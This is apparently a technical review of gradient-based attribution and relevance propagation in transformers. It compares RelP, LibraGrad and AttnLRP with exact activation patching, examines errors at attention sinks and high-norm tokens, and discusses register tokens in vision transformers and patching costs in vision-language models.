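Higher-order terms and path integration improve on the ordinary gradient by computing more derivatives, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass. LRP divides the output score among the activations of each layer in turn, from last to first, using rules that preserve the total. In text-only language models, this brings estimates for ordinary tokens much closer to the results of exact patching, with almost no extra compute. At a high-norm token, LRP's estimates are exact for some interventions but can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient's for others.

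### What conservation means

In LRP, an activation's share of the score is its relevance. The simplest way to calculate it is Gradient × Input:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂M/∂xᵢ

This is the attribution-patching estimate for setting xᵢ to zero, with the sign reversed. A layer with inputs x and outputs y conserves relevance if

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

A linear layer without a bias conserves relevance automatically. If y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, then y is 11, and the two inputs receive 8/11 and 3/11 of y's relevance. When every layer conserves relevance, the input scores add up to the output, so the method is complete.

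Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified two parts of a transformer where Gradient × Input breaks this rule. For LayerNorm, they proved that

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var(x)/(Var(x) + ε)) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

where ε is the small constant in the denominator. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 0.04, which is typical of a vector whose coordinates have magnitudes near 0.2, only 0.025% of the relevance gets through. For a sink with 4,096 coordinates and a length of 2,000, the share is about one hundred-millionth. The cause is the one that made the estimate for zero ablation vanish: the gradient has no component along the vector itself.

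The residual path preserves part of the total relevance. In a block that computes h′ = h + F(Norm(h)), the relevance at h′ splits into a part for h and a part for F's output. Gradient × Input passes the first part down unchanged but loses nearly all of the second, so the scores leave out most of what F contributed.

In an attention head, the output depends on the tokens twice, through their values and through the attention weights. Ali and colleagues showed that the relevance of a head's inputs exceeds or falls short of the output's relevance by

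2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂M/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance between the attention scores q and the token vectors x under the attention weights of token j. (This form assumes that both average to zero under those weights.) The covariance is rarely zero, because the scores are calculated from the same vectors. The factor of 2 appears because a score is the product of a query and a key, and the gradient gives each of them full credit.

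Mehri and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, counting the relevance of bias parameters as FullGrad does. If two functions are each complete, the scores for their product add up to twice the output, and the scores for their quotient add up to zero. They also proved that the scores for LayerNorm add up to a total that approaches zero as ε approaches zero. A transformer contains both products and quotients, so the ordinary gradient counts some contributions twice and drops others.

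### Four rules and how to implement them

The remedy treats part of each problematic layer as a constant in the backward pass, leaving the model's output unchanged. In the formulas below, const(z) has the value z but a gradient of zero, like `z.detach()` in PyTorch.

| Rule | Formula | One-line implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | oᵢ = Σⱼ const(αᵢⱼ) vⱼ | `o = attn.detach() @ v` |
| Frozen normalization | y = (x − x̄) / const(√(Var(x) + ε)) | `y = (x - mean) / std.detach()` |
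| Identity rule for GELU and SiLU | y = x · const(Φ(x)) or x · const(σ(x)) | `y = x * gate.detach()` |
| Half rule for gated products | y = ½ab + ½const(ab) | `y = 0.5*a*b + 0.5*(a*b).detach()` |

Freezing the attention weights turns a head into a linear layer with those weights, so all relevance flows through the values and none reaches the queries and keys.

Frozen normalization similarly turns LayerNorm into a division by a fixed number. For RMSNorm, the same line works without subtracting the mean.

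The identity rule applies to activation functions that multiply their input by a smooth gate, which is the cumulative normal distribution Φ in GELU and the logistic function σ in SiLU. The rule holds the gate constant, so the slope equals the output divided by the input. At x = −1, for example, GELU returns −0.159. Setting x to zero therefore raises the output by 0.159, exactly as the identity rule predicts. The ordinary slope is −0.083, which predicts a change with the wrong sign. For a change in x from −1 to 1, however, the identity rule predicts an increase of 0.317, while the true increase is 1.

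The half rule, which GIM also uses, handles blocks such as SwiGLU, which multiply two functions of the same input.

As the identity rule shows, these rules replace the tangent at the current activation, which the ordinary gradient follows, with a straight line from that activation to zero. They should therefore work best when the intervention sets the activation to zero.

### How the methods differ

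Ali and colleagues introduced the rules for attention and normalization in transformers and used the ordinary gradient everywhere else. They tested this method on text, images and molecules and reported that it outperformed existing methods on most tasks. Mehri and colleagues' method, LibraGrad, uses all four rules. Under its theory, one can repair a product by scaling the two gradients so that their shares add up to 1 or by cutting one of them completely. LibraGrad halves both gradients for gated products and cuts one for attention, activation functions and normalization.

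AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), it applies the half rule to the product of query and key and to the product of attention weight and value, and leaves the softmax derivative unchanged. Its other rules match those in the table.

Relevance patching (RelP) brings the rules to activation patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, a team that includes Nanda, replaced the gradient in the attribution-patching formula with a coefficient ρ from the modified backward pass:

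Δ̂ = ρ · δ

The change δ is still the difference between the replacement activation and the original one, so RelP isn't limited to zero ablation. It needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching. The RelP paper lists frozen attention among the available rules but doesn't use it in its experiments, so its results provide no evidence about that rule.

### Deletion tests on vision transformers

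Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on eight families of image models. One of their main measures was a deletion test, which hides parts of an image, starting with those the method ranks as most relevant, and tracks how quickly the model's prediction changes. A higher score means a better ranking. The table shows average scores for the vision transformer ViT-B over four datasets, with 1,000 images from each. A random ranking scores 26.9.

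| Method | Ordinary gradient | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| XGradCAM+, which weights activation maps by gradients | 41.9 | 59.4 |
| AttCAT, which combines gradients with attention weights | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| FullGrad+, which adds up scores from every layer and bias | 48.1 | 62.8 |

The rules improved all four averages, but FullGrad+ gained 14.7 points and Input × Gradient only 1.1. On a set of medical X-rays, Input × Gradient dropped from 25.5 to 21.6. Completeness at the input can't be the main reason for the gains, because Input × Gradient uses the same rules and gained little. FullGrad+ also uses the activations of every intermediate layer, and the repaired gradient seems to be most useful in those layers.

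Other complete methods did no better. Integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness by construction, averaged 36.6, and AttnLRP averaged 40.6. The method of Ali and colleagues averaged 33.9, below the ordinary gradient. Raw attention weights, which are not designed to preserve a total, reached 43.1.

These scores are only indirect evidence about high-norm tokens. The test hides many parts of the input image together, before any massive activation has formed. It measures how well a method ranks parts of the whole image, so a method could score well and still be wrong about the few patches that become sinks. The eight families included CLIP and DeiT3, in which other researchers have found high-norm tokens, but a score averaged over whole images doesn't measure the rules' accuracy at those tokens.

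*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such rankings. It compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using measures of faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and computing time. Rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. Methods based on class activation maps (CAM), which highlight the regions that support a class, led the usual localization test on most models. A stricter test with pixel-level outlines showed that they led mostly because scores on the usual test had reached their ceiling. A common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished between the methods.

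AttnLRP was the only method in that benchmark based on relevance rules, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16. The other six use attention within local windows, linear attention or a mix of attention and convolutions, and lack the attention matrix that the benchmark's implementation of AttnLRP needs. The benchmark therefore can't show whether relevance rules work across vision architectures.

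### Agreement with exact patching in language models

RelP provides a more direct test, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its estimates with exact effects. They used eight text-only models and 100 pairs of prompts in which two names trade places, as in Nanda's sentences about John and Mary. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for five of the models. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

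| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

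The improvement is largest where Nanda had reported problems, in the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. For GPT-2 Large's feed-forward outputs, attribution patching was useless and RelP nearly matched the exact effects. Across all eight models, RelP did worse than attribution patching only on GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, and only slightly. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where its residual-stream correlation of 0.549 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

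A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are the right size, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large. A high correlation is enough for choosing which components to test exactly, but not for reporting how much a token matters.

As in the other tests with paired prompts, the strongest sink is the same in both runs, because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the names and neither begins with a name.

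Frozen normalization is well suited to the tokens that do change, which a short calculation makes clear. Suppose that a vector z replaces x. The frozen rule divides z by the length of x, while the model divides it by its own length. Subtracting the true change from the estimate gives an error of

√d · |‖z‖/‖x‖ − 1|

for any nonzero z, ignoring ε. The error depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. If z is as long as x, the estimate of the normalized vector is exact, whatever direction z points in. The ordinary gradient is inaccurate in that case if the directions differ a lot. Ordinary tokens at the same position in two similar prompts often have similar lengths, which probably explains much of RelP's advantage in the residual stream.

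### Frozen normalization at a high-norm token

At a sink, the two lengths usually differ, and the result depends on the replacement. The table uses the vector (100, 1) from the earlier discussion of normalization and shows how both coordinates change after RMSNorm.

| Replacement | True change | Ordinary gradient | Frozen normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) → (0, 0) | (−1.41, −0.014) | (0, 0) | (−1.41, −0.014) |
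| (100, 1) → (50, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −0.007) |
| (100, 1) → (90, 1) | (−0.00002, +0.0016) | (−0.00001, +0.0014) | (−0.14, 0) |
| (100, 1) → (1, 1) | (−0.41, +0.99) | (−0.0001, +0.014) | (−1.40, 0) |
| (1, 1) → (100, 1) | (+0.41, −0.99) | (+49.5, −49.5) | (+99, 0) |

Frozen normalization is exact when the whole vector goes to zero, where the ordinary gradient fails completely. When the vector is only halved, RMSNorm cancels the change, so the next block receives the same input. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no effect, but the frozen rule predicts that half the signal disappears.

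In the fourth row, where an ordinary vector replaces the sink, the frozen estimate gets the direction of the first coordinate's change right but makes the change more than three times too large, and it misses the second coordinate's rise completely. The error has length 1.39, compared with 1.06 for the ordinary gradient and 1.07 for predicting no change. The frozen rule keeps dividing by the sink's large norm, so it predicts that the next block receives almost nothing, whereas in the real intervention the block receives the new content at full strength.

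The comparison is more favourable to frozen normalization if the replacement is perpendicular to the sink. With 4,096 coordinates, a sink of length 2,000 and an ordinary replacement vector of length 12.8, frozen normalization has an error of 63.6 and the ordinary gradient an error of 90.2. The true change removes the sink's direction and adds the replacement's. Frozen normalization predicts the removal correctly but not the addition, and the ordinary gradient predicts almost none of either. Frozen normalization will therefore be useful if later layers respond mainly to the loss of the massive activation, but misleading if they respond mainly to the content that replaces it.

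Frozen normalization can also predict a large change where there is almost none when comparing two images or texts. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B varies by about 6% between texts. If such a coordinate falls from 2,000 to 1,880 while the others stay small, its normalized value changes by less than 0.001. The frozen rule predicts a drop of 3.84 because it treats the denominator as constant when it also falls. The ordinary gradient is nearly correct here, as it was for other exchanges of one sink for another.

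For zero ablation, the rules can also correct the error that begins at the late block, which normally cancels a massive activation. In the earlier Llama 2 7B example, where the coordinate is 2,000, the ordinary gradient misses this block's response to the zeroing. Freezing the normalization includes that response, but the late block is roughly quadratic in its input, so the ordinary derivative would predict +4,000. The half rule reduces this to +2,000, which balances the −2,000 on the residual path. This calculation assumes the idealized amplifier described earlier, so the balance would be less exact in a real model.

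Relevance rules still depend on the starting point. When a sink replaces an ordinary token at the input of the block that writes massive activations, the original vector may be nearly perpendicular to the amplifier's direction. The slope there is then close to zero, and halving it still leaves it close to zero. Relevance rules can therefore trace a massive activation that exists in the original run, but they won't predict that a new one will form.

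### Frozen attention at a sink

When attention weights are frozen, a token receives relevance only through its value vector. Consider a head with output o = αv + (1 − α)u, where α is the attention weight on the sink, v is the sink's value vector, and u is the weighted average of the other value vectors. The sink's contribution is αv, which is nearly zero when v is nearly zero. This equals the effect of blocking the sink without renormalizing the other weights, which subtracts exactly αv from the output.

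Frozen attention gives the sink a relevance of 0, which is wrong if deleting the sink means removing it from the sequence and letting the other weights grow. In the example with 197 tokens, the sink holds 0.991 of the attention and the head's output is 0.009u. Deleting the sink raises the output to u. If u adds 1 to the model's score, the deletion raises the score by 0.991. Frozen attention assigns 0 to the sink and 0.009 to the other tokens, which adds up to the head's actual contribution but misses the effect of the deletion.

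Checking the sum of the relevance scores can't reveal this mistake. Scores of −0.991 for the sink and +1.000 for the other tokens would also add up to 0.009, satisfying conservation, but they would give the correct effect of deleting the sink.

Conservation can prevent relevance scores from matching the true effects of removing tokens. In the self-repair example from Edin and colleagues, two of three tokens can replace each other. Frozen attention gives the tokens relevance scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the output of 1. But removing any one token leaves the output at 1, so the exact effects are all zero, and any scores that add up to 1 must be wrong about at least one removal. The relevance scores instead divide the output among the tokens that supplied it.

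AttnLRP preserves some of the key's influence, but it doesn't solve the saturation problem. When the sink's score falls from 10 to 0 in the example, the head's output changes by 0.986u, but the ordinary gradient estimates a change of only 0.087u. The two half rules that Arora and colleagues describe reduce the key's gradient to a quarter of its value, which lowers the estimate to 0.022u.

Yet letting attribution pass through the attention weights helped when Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods on four text-only models. They used the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues had tested GIM, but scored whole components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, instead of connections. Across 12 combinations of model and task, Gradient × Input averaged 0.46, and their version of RelP, which includes frozen attention, averaged 0.72. Restoring the ordinary gradient through the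 attention weights breaks conservation but raised RelP's average to 0.85. AttnLRP reached 1.32.

They also tried a new rule that conserves relevance at the softmax, but it averaged only 0.56 when combined with half rules like AttnLRP's. In this comparison, conserving relevance more strictly made the ranking worse, while passing relevance through the queries and keys improved it.

However, the benchmark doesn't measure how well a method estimates the effect of intervening on a single component. Ranking components by their exact patching effects gave an average score of 1.15 over the same 12 combinations, lower than AttnLRP's. A method can therefore select a better group of components than exact patching does while being less accurate about each component's own effect.

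### Which interventions suit the rules

The rules are most useful for ordinary tokens and for zero ablation. RelP is a good first choice for patching ordinary residual-stream vectors and feed-forward outputs between similar prompts, at least in models like those tested. When a high-norm token's whole vector is zeroed, frozen normalization corrects the estimate at the next block's input. It should not be combined with frozen attention, because zeroing the vector also changes the token's key and therefore the attention weights of every token that attends to it. A researcher can instead recompute the softmax exactly and use the relevance rules for the layers after it.

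The ordinary treatment of normalization is better for comparing two images that both have a sink at the token in question. If an ordinary patch replaces the sink, neither treatment is reliable, but calculating the new normalized vector exactly takes almost no computation. An estimate of the effect of deleting a sink, or of blocking it with renormalization, must include the resulting change in the model's attention weights.

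These recommendations for sinks come from the formulas. The deletion scores on vision transformers don't isolate high-norm patches, and the RelP correlations come from text prompts whose first token never changes, so neither measures the error at a high-norm visual token.

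## Do register tokens repair attribution or move the problem?

Registers move a vision transformer's high-norm vectors from image patches to extra tokens. Gradient estimates should therefore become more accurate at the patches, but the errors from normalization and saturated attention can reappear at the registers. No published study appears to compare gradient estimates with exact effects in matched models with and without registers. The evidence so far consists of norms, attention maps and task scores, so the effect on gradient accuracy has to be inferred from the formulas for normalization and softmax.

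### Trained registers

A trained register starts as the same learned vector for every image, and the model discards it at the output. Darcet and colleagues took the idea from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model, and trained three kinds of vision transformer, each with and without four registers. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model without registers.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery |
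|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% / 84.7% | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% / 78.1% | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% / 84.8% | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Adding registers changed object discovery most. The test used LOST, an algorithm that locates objects without labels by comparing the features of different patches, so a few patches with unusual features can distort its results. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and four added less than 2% to the computation.

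Registers didn't help OpenCLIP in object discovery, because for this model LOST used the value vectors from the attention layers, which showed no outliers even without registers. The outliers appeared in the keys and queries. A high-norm patch in such a model may affect other tokens mainly by attracting their attention, and an attribution method that freezes the attention weights would miss this effect.

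The information in the high-norm patches moved to the registers along with the high norms. On the aircraft photographs, a classifier trained on a high-norm patch from a DINOv2 model without registers was 73.3% accurate, and one trained on the register of a model with one register was 71.1% accurate. Ordinary patches hardly changed. A linear model predicted their position with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with them.

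*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* could check these claims only on DINOv2, the one family in its study with public versions both with and without registers. It confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest model. ImageNet accuracy rose in all four sizes, by 0.38 to 0.68 percentage points. But the small and base models gained about as much as the others, even though they have no visible outliers to remove. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that registers fixed the outliers, and even weaker evidence about gradients.

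### Registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a few feed-forward neurons produce the outliers. A neuron here is one entry of a feed-forward block's intermediate vector, after the activation function. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the affected patches. In DINOv2 ViT-L, they appear at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

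These "register neurons" make it possible to add a register to a finished model:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold, which was 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2.
2. Average each neuron's activation at the marked patches, over all layers up to a chosen depth, and select the neurons with the highest averages (10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2).
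3. Add one token to the input, with all its coordinates set to zero.
4. During each forward pass, copy every selected neuron's highest activation to the added token and set that neuron to zero at all other tokens.

The high norm and the [CLS] token's attention then move to the added token, and the same procedure can move them to any patch. When Jiang and colleagues edited randomly chosen neurons instead, the outliers did not move, even when those neurons were given equally high activations. The difference comes from the register neurons' output weights, which are unusually large in a few shared coordinates.

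The table compares three versions of DINOv2 ViT-L. The last two rows measure how well the [CLS] token's attention map in the last layer matches the outline of the main object.

| Measure | Original | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation overlap | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
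| Object discovery | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Attention map, overlap with object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Attention map, pixel accuracy | 87.6% | 91.4% | 87.6% |

The test-time register gives most of the benefit of trained ones. But in the attention maps, trained registers improved pixel accuracy while reducing overlap with the object, so a map that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily follow the object better. These maps show attention weights, not gradients.

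Jiang and colleagues also added a test-time register to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a multimodal model, but did not pass the register to the decoder. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. The outlier tokens disappeared from the decoder's attention to the image. An encoder register can't be expected to remove sinks that form inside the decoder, because those have a different origin.

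### What the register holds

Adding registers moves the outlier without removing it, since the largest DINOv2 model has massive activations in one of its registers. Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that fixing all the registers at their averages barely changed ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that registers act as learned biases. Darcet and colleagues had described registers as storage for information about the whole image, and classifiers trained on registers can recover such information.

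Jiang and colleagues provide evidence for something in between. They built a single vector from the four registers of a trained DINOv2 ViT-L by taking the largest value in each coordinate. In the last attention layer, this vector's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the four registers' combined contribution. Large constant values therefore explain most, but not all, of what the registers contribute there.

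The constant itself appears to be essential. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero everywhere, without copying their activations to an added token, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. With the added token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. If trained registers behave the same way, swapping a register between two images will have a small effect, and removing its large values will have a much larger one. Sun and colleagues tested only replacement by averages.

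### What improves at the patches

With register tokens, patch norms return to the ordinary range, as Darcet and colleagues measured in all three model families. The effect on the gradient follows from the normalization formula. When a vector is ten times as long as its perpendicular replacement, the estimated change in the normalized vector is about 14 times too small. When the two have the same length, the estimate is 71% of the true size. That error is still noticeable, but it is probably small enough for most attribution methods.

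Moving an outlier into a register also restores the content of the background patch it occupied, so later layers can use that content again and the gradient can measure how much they use it. To show how thoroughly outliers hide a patch's content, Jiang and colleagues moved them onto misleading text written across photographs. The text had caused CLIP to misclassify 50.5% of the images. Moving the outliers onto it reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as replacing the text's pixels with their average colour (7.6%).

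Saturated attention remains a problem even for the patches. A patch's query determines how much the patch attends to the register, so in a head where the register receives nearly all the attention, the gradient with respect to that query is nearly zero. It will underestimate the effect of a new query that moves the attention elsewhere, as it did when the sink was another patch. Registers should therefore reduce the normalization error at patches much more than they reduce the softmax error.

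### What stays wrong at the register

Both sources of error remain at the register itself, and the effect of normalization on the gradient may be worse there. The model discards registers at the output, so a register can affect the result only when other tokens attend to it, and each block normalizes the register's long vector before attention. By contrast, when a model uses its output patches directly, as LLaVA does, part of an outlier patch's gradient returns along the residual path without passing through a later block's normalization.

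If the register's vector keeps roughly the same direction through the later layers, gradient estimates should follow the same pattern as at other sinks. The estimated effect of setting the register to zero should be close to zero, whatever the true effect, while the estimated effect of replacing it with the same register from another image should be accurate. No experiment has yet tested this on registers.

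Registers do make exact measurement easier. Unlike a high-norm patch, a trained register is always in the same position, so its average is well defined. There are also few registers, so testing four of them after each of 24 layers takes 96 forward passes per image, compared with 6,144 for 256 patches. A researcher can therefore measure the registers exactly and use the gradient only for the patches.

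### Relevance that ends outside the image

An attribution map has a value for each image patch but none for a register. Suppose a conservative relevance rule distributes an output score of 10 and, at some middle layer, assigns 7 units to patches and 3 to a register. Further back, 1 of these 3 units returns to the patches from which the register collected information, and the other 2 follow the register's residual path to its learned starting vector. The map then adds up to 8 because it omits the 2 units assigned to the starting vector, which is the same for every image.

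In a model without registers, those 2 units would probably be assigned to a background patch and appear as a bright spot. The map with registers looks better, but the model may depend on the constant just as much. Leaving out the 2 units is right when comparing images, but a researcher who wants to know what the model depends on should report the register's share next to the map. Spreading that share over the patches would attribute the effect of a learned parameter to them.

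Test-time registers complicate attribution because each register neuron's activation is copied from the patch where it is highest. If the program treats the copying as part of the computation, the backward pass sends that neuron's gradient to that single patch, and the bright background spot may return. If the program treats the copies as constants, this part of the attribution disappears. Neither choice affects the model's output, so two researchers could obtain different maps from what looks like the same model.

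Second, the register starts as a vector of zeros, so multiplying the gradient by this input always gives zero. The gradient alone can be enormous, because LayerNorm is so steep at a zero vector. Jiang and colleagues also tried starting the register at the average patch vector, which avoids the extreme slope, and a classifier trained on it reached the same ImageNet accuracy (84.5%).

### Separating long vectors from attention sinks

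An outlier in a standard model usually has both a long vector and a large share of the attention, so researchers can't tell from an inaccurate estimate there which of the two caused the error. They could find out by testing models that have one property without the other, but so far they have trained such models only on text.

V-scale, the change to the value path with which Chen and colleagues tested their account of massive activations, is one example. It replaces each value vector v with

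v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones shrink, and so do the gradients that return through them. Sinks typically have short value vectors, so V-scale mainly weakens the gradient at sinks. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from 40.3 times to 5.6 times that of the other early tokens (the median over layers). Its massive activations shrank considerably, but it still attracted most of its usual attention. A larger model with 1 billion parameters showed the same separation and performed about as well as a standard model on ordinary language tasks.

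Chen and colleagues also trained a control model in which V-scale affected only the backward pass, and massive activations shrank about as much as with full V-scale. The control is better for testing attribution because full V-scale introduces a nonlinearity of its own. When ‖v‖² is much smaller than C, v̂ grows with the cube of v's length, so the gradient estimate for setting v to zero is three times too large, even before any error from the rest of the network. In the control, a researcher can switch the modification off after training, so that it doesn't distort the estimates, and compute true gradients for an otherwise standard transformer.

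*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, tests more combinations in its normalization experiments. All the models in the table have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of text.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm, 32 heads of 128 dimensions | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra RMSNorm at each block's output | 520 | 44.7% |
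| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% |
| Standard pre-norm, 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 1,205 | 11.0% |

The extra RMSNorm prevents extreme values from building up by limiting how much a block can add to the residual stream, but sinks remain nearly as common as before. The last row comes closest to the opposite case, with large activations but few sinks. A further design, gated attention, lets the current hidden vector scale down a head's output. With a separate gate for each head or each channel, it eliminated the sinks and nearly all of the large activations, so it can serve as a control without either property.

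A researcher could replace the first token's vector with an ordinary one in each model and compare the estimated and exact effects. If normalization causes most of the error, the estimates should improve in the models with small activations, even though those models still have sinks. If saturated attention is the main cause, the estimates should stay poor in those models and improve in the model with many small heads. If the error falls only when a model has neither large activations nor saturated attention, then either one is enough to make the estimate inaccurate.

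The designs have confounds. DynamicTanh itself flattens the slope for large inputs, and the model with 512 heads predicts text slightly less well (a perplexity of 10.7 compared with 10.1). The sink ratio also doesn't measure saturation directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. At a weight of 0.35, the softmax slope is close to its maximum, so the attention is not saturated. The experiment therefore requires the distribution of attention weights in each model.

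For vision transformers, the nearest equivalent is a preliminary proposal by Jiang and colleagues to replace the test-time register with attention biases, so that no token in the residual stream has a high norm. This would keep the constant contribution to attention without training a new model.

### A matched test

The three versions of DINOv2 ViT-L provide most of what is needed for a direct test in vision. The original and the version with registers added at test time share all their weights, so a difference between them can't come from separate training runs. Testing the version trained with registers would show whether the result also holds for a model that learned to use them.

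The outcome could be the score of the correct ImageNet class, computed from the [CLS] token alone. Patches and registers then both affect the score only through attention, which makes their errors comparable. The researcher should identify the outliers in the original model from the norms in the second-to-last layer, because Jiang and colleagues found that the largest patch norms fall in the last one. (This may explain why the 2026 reproduction saw tokens in ViT-L that dominated the last attention map but had unremarkable norms at the output. The last attention layer reads the vectors before their norms fall.)

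For each image, the test would then compare the exact effect with the gradient estimate at four kinds of position, in layers before and after layer 17. The last column gives the expected result in the later layers if registers only move the problem.

| Position | Versions | Replacement | Expected error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | All three | Ordinary patch from another image | Moderate and similar in all versions |
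| Outlier patch | Original | Average outlier | Small |
| Outlier patch | Original | Ordinary patch, or zero | Large |
| Same patch position after the outlier has moved | Both register versions | Ordinary patch from another image | Close to that of an ordinary patch |
| Register | Both register versions | Average register | Small |
| Register | Both register versions | Ordinary patch, or zero | As large as at the outlier patch |

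If the errors in the last row are small, registers do more than move the problem. If the errors in the fourth row stay large, the patches' attention to the register is probably distorting the estimates, and computing the softmax exactly should reduce them. Repeating the estimates with exact normalization would measure that step's contribution separately.

The results should be reported separately for each kind of position, because in an overall average a few hundred ordinary patches would hide the errors of a handful of outliers. Absolute errors should be reported alongside relative ones, since a relative error means little when the exact effect is nearly zero. Mehri and colleagues also score attribution maps by their completeness and by their agreement with object outlines. Both measures would be useful additions, calculated with and without the register's share in the total. Neither can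 replace the exact effects, because a map can follow an object's outline closely and still give the wrong size for the effect of changing a token.

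## How accurate is gradient attribution on the visual tokens of multimodal models, and how should it be checked?

Researchers use attribution patching to rank visual tokens and to find the attention heads that process them, because exact patching needs thousands of times as many passes through the model. Few have compared the estimates with exact effects in multimodal models, and no published comparison appears to separate sink tokens from other tokens. A few hundred exact patches per image would be enough for that comparison.

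### What exact patching costs

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL has a 28-layer decoder, taken from Qwen2.5-7B. An image of about 1,120 × 840 pixels is split into 4,800 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which the connector merges into 1,200 visual tokens. Patching each visual token separately after every layer takes 28 × 1,200 = 33,600 forward passes for one image and one question.

At an assumed five passes per second for a prompt of this length on one data-centre GPU, this takes 6,720 seconds, or almost 1.9 hours. A hundred image-question pairs would take nearly eight days. Zhang and colleagues measured a much higher speed on the text-only Qwen3-8B, about 0.009 seconds per exact check, but their prompts were short and they ran 16 checks at a time.

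Patching time also depends on the size of the image. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, which also has 28 layers, on images with a median of only 132 visual tokens. Patching every token at every layer for an image of that size takes 3,696 passes, or about 12 minutes at the same speed.

Changing a token after layer 10 doesn't affect the results of layers 1 to 10 or, in a causal decoder, the results for any earlier token. A program that stores and reuses these results needs only about a quarter of the computation, which reduces the time from 1.9 hours to roughly half an hour. Not every model allows both savings. In Gemma-3, image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so changing one affects them all (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

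Attribution patching takes about a second at this speed, but more elaborate gradient methods are slower. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that building a graph of the interactions between features in Gemma-3 took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU for one simple question about an image.

Another way to save time is to change many tokens at once. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks tokens by their attribution scores, divides them into at most 20 groups, and blurs the corresponding parts of the image group by group. This takes 21 passes. It tests the ranking as a whole, but with 1,200 tokens each group has 60 members, so the effect of a single sink can't be separated from that of the rest of its group.

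### Tests of visual-token rankings

Bhutani and colleagues came closest to testing attribution patching on visual tokens. They collected questions that a model answered correctly from a clean photograph but wrongly from a degraded copy, such as a blurred or noisy one. In the degraded run, they used attribution patching to estimate how much restoring each visual token's clean vector would raise the log-probability of the clean-image answer. They then restored the clean vectors in order of these estimates and counted how many it took to recover half of the answers that restoring every token recovers.

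The table gives these counts for visual tokens at the connector's output. Gemma 4 has no vision encoder, so its row is for an early decoder layer. The other columns show the results of ranking tokens by gradient length, by the size of the change, by the norm of the clean vector, or at random.

| Model | Attribution patching | Gradient length | Size of change | Highest norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
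| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.2 | 28.9 | 208.6 | 252.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.6 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 | 27.9 |
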